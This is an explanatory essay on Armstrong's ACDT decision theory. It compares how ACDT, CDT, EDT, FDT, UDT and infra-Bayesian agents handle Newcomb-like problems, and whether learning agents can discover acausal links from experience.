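But an updateful FDT agent should not pay the driver. MacDermott and colleagues find that it two-boxes in transparent Newcomb, where the agent can see the million before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one-boxing in that problem is exactly equivalent to paying the driver.

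The conflict seems to arise because Armstrong does not specify when the agent takes account of being in town. Suppose its graph has an arrow from its decision to the driver's prediction. If it *updates last*, it sets its decision to "refuse" and then conditions on being in town. That leaves only the cases in which the driver misjudged it, where refusing saves $1,000. The formula for updateful FDT works this way.

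Armstrong's verdict requires the agent to *update first* on the fact that it is in town. Unless it was already almost certain to refuse, the agent concludes that the driver probably read it correctly. It then sets its decision to "refuse" and follows the arrows in its causal graph forward again. In this recalculation, the driver foresees the refusal and drives off, so the agent prefers to pay.

An agent that updates first behaves in town as if it could still be left in the desert. Schwarz thinks this kind of reasoning is absurd when an FDT agent uses it to refuse a blackmailer who has already made his threat. He writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The agent would also have difficulty learning the arrow, because it decides whether to pay only on trips where it got the lift.

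### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, introduced a problem in which information about the agent's choice is misleading. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and foresees how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house is sound and she will pay, or the house is infested and she will not. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".)

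An EDT agent pays, because paying is conclusive evidence that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, because they think their choice doesn't affect whether the house has termites. The FDT agent, unlike the CDT agent, thinks its choice affects whether the letter comes.

Armstrong wants an ACDT agent to reach the same view as an FDT agent. The ACDT agent considers arrows from its decision to the letter and to the termites. He says that after enough similar problems, it will learn that only the arrow to the letter makes its forecasts more accurate, and it will refuse to pay. He accepts that it may need more evidence than a CDT agent does.

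Armstrong gives no figures. To illustrate what evidence ACDT would need, suppose there are 1,000 houses, 10 of them infested, and the predictor never errs.

| | Owners would pay | Owners would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 990 | 10 |
| Total paid to the predictor | $990,000 | $0 |
| Termite damage | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Infested houses among those sent letters | 0% | 100% |
| Infested houses overall | 1% | 1% |

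Paying loses $990,000 and prevents no damage. But an agent that learns only from rounds with a letter will always find a sound house when it pays and an infested one when it refuses. The agent cannot tell whether its decision controls the termites or, as in the correct graph, the decision and the termites together determine whether a letter comes, because both graphs predict these results perfectly.

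The agent therefore also has to learn from rounds without a letter. It makes no decision in those rounds, so it would have to record what it would have done. An agent that refuses to pay quickly learns that refusing does not cause termites, because in 99% of rounds it gets no letter and has a sound house. An agent that pays keeps getting letters that seem to confirm that paying works. On average, it hands over $99,000 before its first infested house shows that paying does not keep termites away.

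Even with the correct graph, the agent's choice depends on whether it updates on the letter before or after setting its decision. If it updates afterwards, setting the decision to "pay" and conditioning on the letter leaves only sound houses, while setting it to "refuse" leaves only infested ones, so the agent pays. If it updates first, its estimate of the termites is the same for both options, so it has no reason to pay. MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT and EDT intuitively recommend different choices in this problem, but their formula for updateful FDT, taken literally, appears to make the agent pay.

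### Counterfactual mugging and the policy node

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case that basic ACDT handles differently from UDT. Omega, which is always honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet Omega again.

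Before the toss, being an agent who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin lands tails, paying only loses $100. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents refuse when asked, but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined. A UDT agent pays. In Dai's treatment, it considers both outcomes of the toss, and pays if paying makes Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. With Nesov's payoffs, an increase of more than one percentage point is enough.

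Armstrong says basic ACDT refuses to pay. The agent makes its decision only if the coin lands tails, when it can no longer get the $10,000. If the coin lands heads, there is no decision for the graph to link to the money. Updating first makes no difference here. In the hitchhiker's graph, its choice can change whether it gets to town, but no choice in this graph can change how the coin landed.

Armstrong thinks that if the game came up often, the agent might notice that those who pay on tails are rewarded on heads, and learn to pay. But he considers this too much of a hack, even for ACDT. He prefers to replace the decision node with a node for the agent's policy or code, and to cut and add arrows there. The policy "pay on tails" affects what happens whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the agent can see that the policy is worth $4,950.

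MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing a policy works only if the agent also stops conditioning on its observations, a change Armstrong does not mention. An agent that chooses a policy while taking it as given that the coin landed tails still finds that paying costs $100 and gains nothing.

| How the agent chooses | Parfit's hitchhiker | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
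| CDT | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT, or ACDT updating last | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| ACDT updating first (Armstrong's verdicts) | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| UDT, or ACDT with a policy node and no updating | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

ACDT also needs fewer acausal arrows if it uses a policy node. Omega predicts by examining the agent's policy, so an ordinary causal arrow already runs from the policy to the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues find that an updateless version of CDT, with no logical or acausal arrows, one-boxes in both the standard and the transparent Newcomb problems. It still defects against a twin, because changing one player's policy does not physically change the other's. This is the only problem they examine where the policy version of ACDT would need an added arrow.

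### Trade with agents nobody can observe

Acausal trade is a supposed exchange between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other. Each does something the other values because it expects the other to reason the same way. Armstrong compares it to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent never sees the money. The prize may go to a charity the agent supports, but the agent cannot check whether the charity or Omega exists.

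An ACDT agent gets no evidence about such a link, since it sees the same thing whether or not the link is real. If it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the link, those odds never change. An agent that averages over its graphs would then trade only if it expected the other side's contribution to be worth about 1,000 times what it gives up, while one that acts on the most probable graph would never trade.

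Armstrong thinks an ACDT agent could come to trade acausally only in stages. It would first have to get used to drawing arrows to predictors it had met, and then come to trust hypothetical arguments enough to apply them where it could never get evidence. Whether it traded would depend on how it generalised. He allows that a failure to trade may be "a feature not a bug", depending on one's view. That view has some merit, since an agent that traded readily with partners it could not observe might use a lot of its resources on partners that did not exist.

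### What the priors have to supply

Armstrong concludes that ACDT with "the correct priors" is close to several other acausal theories. This is most plausible for Newcomb's problem and the copy prisoner's dilemma, where either experience or a strong prior can supply the arrow missing from the agent's causal graph. In acausal trade, only the prior can supply it. In counterfactual mugging, no prior over the arrows is enough to make an agent pay if it already knows that the coin landed tails and that it will not meet Omega again. To pay, the agent would have to choose policies and stop updating, which would change its decision procedure.

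The other theories also depend heavily on inputs they do not explain. FDT needs a graph of subjunctive dependence, and Dai's agent needs its mathematical intuition. A UDT agent's choice of policy also depends on which predictors it expects to meet. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better once p is above about 33%. ACDT at least offers a possible source for some of the missing information.

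However, an updateless form of EDT might use such information more simply. It conditions on the agent's decision rule but not on the agent's observations, so it requires only information about how agents with different rules tend to fare. MacDermott and colleagues find that it makes the same choices as FDT in Newcomb's problem, transparent Newcomb and the twin prisoner's dilemma. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and it needs neither a theory of logical causation nor any added arrows.

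## Whether an agent can learn the acausal arrows from experience

Armstrong expects his agent to discover the arrow from its decision to Omega's prediction by taking one box a few times and two boxes a few times. Whether this works depends on what Omega can foresee. If Omega can predict each actual choice, the agent will find that one-boxing pays more. If Omega knows only how likely the agent is to take one box, an agent that experiments at random will find that two-boxing pays more.

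### Predicting the act or only its probability

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Standard theory assumes that an outcome depends on the agent's situation and its act. Bell and colleagues let it also depend on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts. They call such a problem a Newcomblike decision process.

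Bell and colleagues use a small version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. They point out that this is an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing pays 9 on average and two-boxing pays 6, and an agent that keeps a running average of the payoff from each act will learn this. The same method works in Armstrong's game against a perfect Omega, where "zero" and "one" each average −1 and leaving pays 0. Armstrong's optimism is justified in these cases, although the agent doesn't need a causal graph to succeed.

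Bell and colleagues focus on a predictor that knows only the probability p that the agent will one-box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, whichever act the agent then takes.

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Average payoff when it one-boxes | Average payoff when it two-boxes | Average payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

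If the agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p, so two-boxing earns 5 more at every p. But the policy earns p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p on average, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. Comparing the two acts under a fixed policy therefore leads to the wrong policy.

Bell and colleagues think this version is more realistic for AI systems, because they can choose pseudo-randomly and anyone with their source code may be able to work out the probabilities. Their example is a self-driving car that randomly picks a careful or an aggressive style each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may well do better in the trial. Once the cars are common and known to be careful, people start cutting them off. The trial could not have revealed this because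 it varied the car's behaviour but not its reputation.

### What a value-based learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent estimates the value of each act and comes to choose the act with the highest estimate, then any policy it converges to must be ratifiable, provided its estimates are then accurate. A policy is ratifiable if every act it selects is best, given that the agent has that policy. Some philosophers have used this condition to defend CDT.

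Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem had settled on one-boxing, with an occasional random experiment. The opaque box would nearly always be full, so the agent would get about 10 from one-boxing and about 15 from each experiment with two-boxing. If its estimates were accurate, it would rate two-boxing higher and switch. If it had settled on two-boxing, it would get about 5 each time and about nothing from an experiment with one-boxing, so it would have no reason to change. It can therefore settle only on two-boxing. Three widely used learning methods (Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA) meet the accuracy condition if the agent never stops experimenting, its learning rates are suitable, and small changes in its policy have only small effects on the outcomes.

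The theorem does not show that the agent's policy will converge. An agent might, for example, average all its past payoffs, rarely experiment and have one-boxed for a long time, a case that Bell and colleagues do not work through. Each experiment with two-boxing yields about 15. When these experiments push the average for two-boxing above 10, the agent switches to two-boxing, the predictor adjusts, and two-boxing starts to yield 5. The average soon falls below 10 again and the agent switches back. Such an agent could one-box in nearly every round without its policy ever converging.

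In one experiment by Bell and colleagues, an agent played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the agent did. A win was worth 1 and a loss −10. The agent kept shifting between moves, and the shifts took longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that it never settles but have not proved it.

An agent that stops experimenting has to meet only the weaker condition that all the acts it still takes have equal payoffs. Always taking the same act meets this condition, even if that act is one-boxing, so an agent that happened to be one-boxing when it stopped experimenting could keep doing so.

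### What this means for ACDT

Bell and colleagues do not discuss ACDT, but their example suggests that the two versions of Armstrong's agent would learn different things. The basic version looks for arrows from its act. If p stays fixed, the act carries no information about the prediction, so adding an arrow between them would not improve the agent's forecasts. The agent has no reason to add one, so it two-boxes.

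It might still add the arrow if its policy changed over time. Suppose it one-boxes with probability 0.9 for half its rounds and 0.1 for the other half. Act and prediction then match in 82% of all rounds, although they are uncorrelated within either half. An agent that pooled its records would expect 8.2 from one-boxing and 6.8 from two-boxing, and would start to one-box. But if it kept experimenting at random, it would often find the opaque box full when it two-boxed, and these mismatches would gradually weaken the evidence for the arrow.

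The version with a policy node does better because it compares values of p rather than acts, and p affects the prediction. If the agent commits to one-boxing in one round and to two-boxing in a later one, and the predictor reads each commitment correctly, the agent gets 10 and then 5. It can therefore learn the connection between p and the prediction almost at once.

However, there are many more policies than acts. An agent with two options in each of ten situations has 20 combinations of situation and act to evaluate, but 1,024 policies, even if it never randomises. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that assign values directly to policies learn to choose the best of those they consider. They also mention newer methods for predicting a policy's value without trying it, but say it remains to be seen how practical these are.

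### Experiments that the predictor prevents

Learning at the level of acts can also fail if the agent reaches the decision only when the predictor expects a particular choice. Chris Leong described this problem on LessWrong in February 2020, a month after Armstrong's post, and called it stuck exploration. In Leong's repeated version of Parfit's hitchhiker, being left in the desert is very bad for the agent but not fatal.

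Suppose the agent usually pays the driver but decides, as an experiment, to refuse the next time it is in town. The driver, a perfect predictor, foresees the refusal and leaves the agent in the desert. The agent still intends to refuse next time, so the driver leaves it behind again. Because the agent never reaches town, it never completes the experiment.

A less accurate driver would let the agent run the experiment, but the result would mislead a basic ACDT agent. If the driver is right 99% of the time, an agent that intends to refuse reaches town about once in 100 trips. There, it finds that refusing saves the fare. Its records from town don't include the other trips, when the same intention left it in the desert.

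Leong's simplest remedy was to schedule experiments by a pseudo-random function of the time, so that an unfinished experiment does not carry over to the next trip. The agent would then escape the loop but might still not understand why, because it would notice only that it paid whenever it was in town. Leong thought an EDT agent could work out from this that someone was probably predicting it. An agent that treats itself as separate from its environment could not infer this directly, though it might add a spurious link to its model.

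One commenter proposed a different fix and credited the idea to ACDT. The agent would start with a probability of paying other than 0 or 1, use it to draw at random whether to pay, and commit to the result before the game started. The driver could read this commitment. After each trip, the agent would adjust the probability and draw again. The commenter expected this to converge on the best probability if there were not too many possible actions and outcomes to compute.

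The fix works because the agent records what follows from each commitment, including the trips that end in the desert. With a perfect driver, one commitment of each kind is enough to show the difference. The proposal is therefore closer to ACDT with a policy node than to the version in which the agent looks for arrows from an act in town. Continuing to experiment is also expensive. If the fare is $1,000 and being left in the desert costs $1,000,000, committing to refuse on 1% of trips adds an average of $9,990 per trip, nearly ten times the fare.

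### Experiments that the predictor cannot foresee

Hiding the experiment from the predictor would avoid stuck exploration, but it can destroy the connection the agent is trying to measure. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this happens to an agent that uses a logical inductor. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and works like a market in which traders bet on them.

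Garrabrant first explains why the agent needs to experiment. Suppose it can take 5 or 10, and its reward is the amount it takes. A trader with most of the market's money could bet that taking the 10 would turn out badly. The agent believes the market price and takes the 5. The bet applies only if the agent takes the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time. To expose such bets, the agent can take each action at random with a small probability, although this could be disastrous if an action is very harmful.

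Now suppose the agent also gets a large bonus if a predictor expected it to take the 5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so it cannot tell when the agent will experiment. Its prediction is therefore the same whether a random experiment leads the agent to the 5 or the 10. The experiments show that taking the 10 gives a slightly larger reward, so the agent learns to take the 10 nearly every time and loses the bonus.

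The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent does not anticipate the agent's random defections, so the agent does better when it defects and learns to do so. The opponent comes to expect defection, but the agent treats this change as unrelated to its own behaviour. The agent fails because act and prediction really are independent in the data from its experiments. CDT's cutting of the links into the action cannot be the cause, since Garrabrant's agent follows EDT.

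A predictor that can foresee the agent's experiments removes this difficulty, because its prediction then changes along with the act. Armstrong's account of how the agent learns therefore works best when the predictor foresees the experiments and the agent can still carry them out. Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect Omega meets both conditions. The hitchhiker problem doesn't, because a driver who foresees that the agent will experiment with refusing to pay leaves the agent behind, and the experiment never happens.

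Garrabrant's second case is a repeated game similar to counterfactual mugging, where even a predictor that foresees experiments does not help the agent. In each round the agent learns a random bit that the predictor doesn't know. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor thinks it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The agent cannot then affect what it would have done had the bit been 0, and when the bit is 0, the prediction makes no difference to its reward. It therefore learns to take the 10 whatever the bit is, although it would earn more overall by taking the 5 whenever the bit was 0. This counts against Armstrong's suggestion that the basic version of ACDT might learn to pay the counterfactual mugger if the game came up often.

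### Rohin Shah's summary and the source-code test

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised both of Armstrong's posts in the Alignment Newsletter in January 2020, without adding his own opinion. According to the summary, the CDT agent loses because "it never learns that it has the wrong causal model", and an agent that could learn a better one would stop playing. Shah's draft had described the CDT agent as trying to randomise, but he changed this after Armstrong corrected it in the comments on *ACDT*.

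The same issue of the newsletter summarises a post in which Stephen Casper suggested a stricter test for acausal links. He argued that decision theory is about which source code an agent should run, and that the relevant correlations are those that still hold when the code changes. Shah liked the idea but noted that people cannot choose their own source code.

Casper's test would help with the problems above. If a designer changes an agent's code from two-boxing to one-boxing, Omega's prediction changes too, so the agent should keep the link between its decision and the prediction. Changing the code of an agent that smokes does not remove a genetic lesion, so that agent should drop the link between smoking and cancer. But the test requires comparing agents with different code, or one agent before and after a code change, so trying different acts under the same code is not enough.

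### Kosoy's alternative

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented on *ACDT* that Armstrong's reasoning was essentially the same as a point she had made earlier. She wrote that philosophers usually assume an agent already has a model of its environment, while she and Armstrong wanted it to learn one. Her example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, AIXI would learn to one-box because its model would predict that one-boxing makes the money appear. It could then count as a CDT agent whose learned "causal" relations differ from physical causation. She added that she had since developed the idea into a "quasi-Bayesian" approach that also wins in counterfactual mugging.

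Armstrong replied that the two approaches were similar, except that hers learns the whole model while his starts with most of it. He also thought that her agent, once it had learned how causation normally works, might spend a lot of effort looking for a physical link between its choice and the box. He expected this to stop mattering eventually, but was unsure whether it would be a problem before then and thought the question needed more testing.

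Kosoy thought some surprise was reasonable, and said she would suspect a trick herself if she met Omega. But an agent that understands physics already knows that everything, including itself, can be predicted from physical laws, so it should be able to treat Omega as a special case of this. Armstrong's worry applies less to ACDT, which doesn't specify what an acausal arrow represents and so gives an agent no built-in reason to look for a mechanism.

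Kosoy's approach became known as infra-Bayesianism. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy present it as a response to the problem that an agent's prior may not include the true environment, and say it leads naturally to an implementation of UDT. The page now directs newcomers to a later introduction by Brittany Gelb, whose *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) also focuses on agents that do not or cannot consider the true environment possible when they start learning.

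An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of possible models without assigning probabilities to them. It picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best. In Newcomb's problem, the set can contain one model in which Omega predicted one-boxing and another in which it predicted two-boxing. An early technique, the "Nirvana trick", gives the agent an infinite reward in any model where its policy contradicts Omega's prediction. The worst case for one-boxing is then $1,000,000, and the worst case for two-boxing is $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

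Leong objected that this trick only reproduces what the modeller assumed, since all the infinite rewards do is remove the cases where Omega is wrong. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the theory do not need the trick, and that the more important question is what an agent can learn when it plays repeatedly. She said ordinary reinforcement learning can fail in repeated Newcomb-like games where an infra-Bayesian learner provably approaches the best reward.

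Her guarantee holds only under a condition she calls pseudocausality. Roughly, the agent's reward must not depend on what it would do after an observation that its hypothesis rules out entirely. A learner that sees such an observation has to discard the hypothesis, so it cannot follow the policy the hypothesis recommends. The condition seems reasonable for a learner, but it excludes some problems involving perfect predictors that UDT is meant to handle.

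### Results from 2025 and 2026

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove learning guarantees for a framework of this kind. Each model gives a set of possible outcome distributions for every action, and the environment may choose any distribution in the set each round, even in response to the agent's past actions. The guarantees are bounds on regret, which is how far the agent's reward falls short of what the best action would guarantee under a correct model.

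In one setting with repeated episodes, their bound on total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so with 100 times as many episodes, the bound on average regret per episode is about a tenth as large. An "action" in this framework can be a whole policy for an episode, and the agent needs to learn about whole policies in Newcomb's problem. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and their examples are robots, self-driving cars and stock trading rather than predictors like Omega.

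Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this type and tested it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Always one-boxing instead of always two-boxing adds $10(2α − 1) to the expected contents of the opaque box and gives up $1, so it pays more when α is above 0.55. In the simulations, the agent one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it.

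This does not show that an agent can learn the link from experience. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and write that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. The agent one-boxes because it compares policies using a correct model of how the prediction depends on them. An ACDT agent with a policy node would do the same if its designers supplied the graph.

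In a separate experiment, the agent did learn. It repeatedly chose between two options. In risky worlds, the option that usually gave the higher reward sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. When nearly all worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly expected them to be safe suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 because it prepared for the worst case, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

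Neither paper builds on ACDT. Armstrong invited readers of *ACDT* to program a neural network that used his method, but a web search finds no such program. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists four pages that link to his post: the newsletter and three comments, all from January and February 2020.
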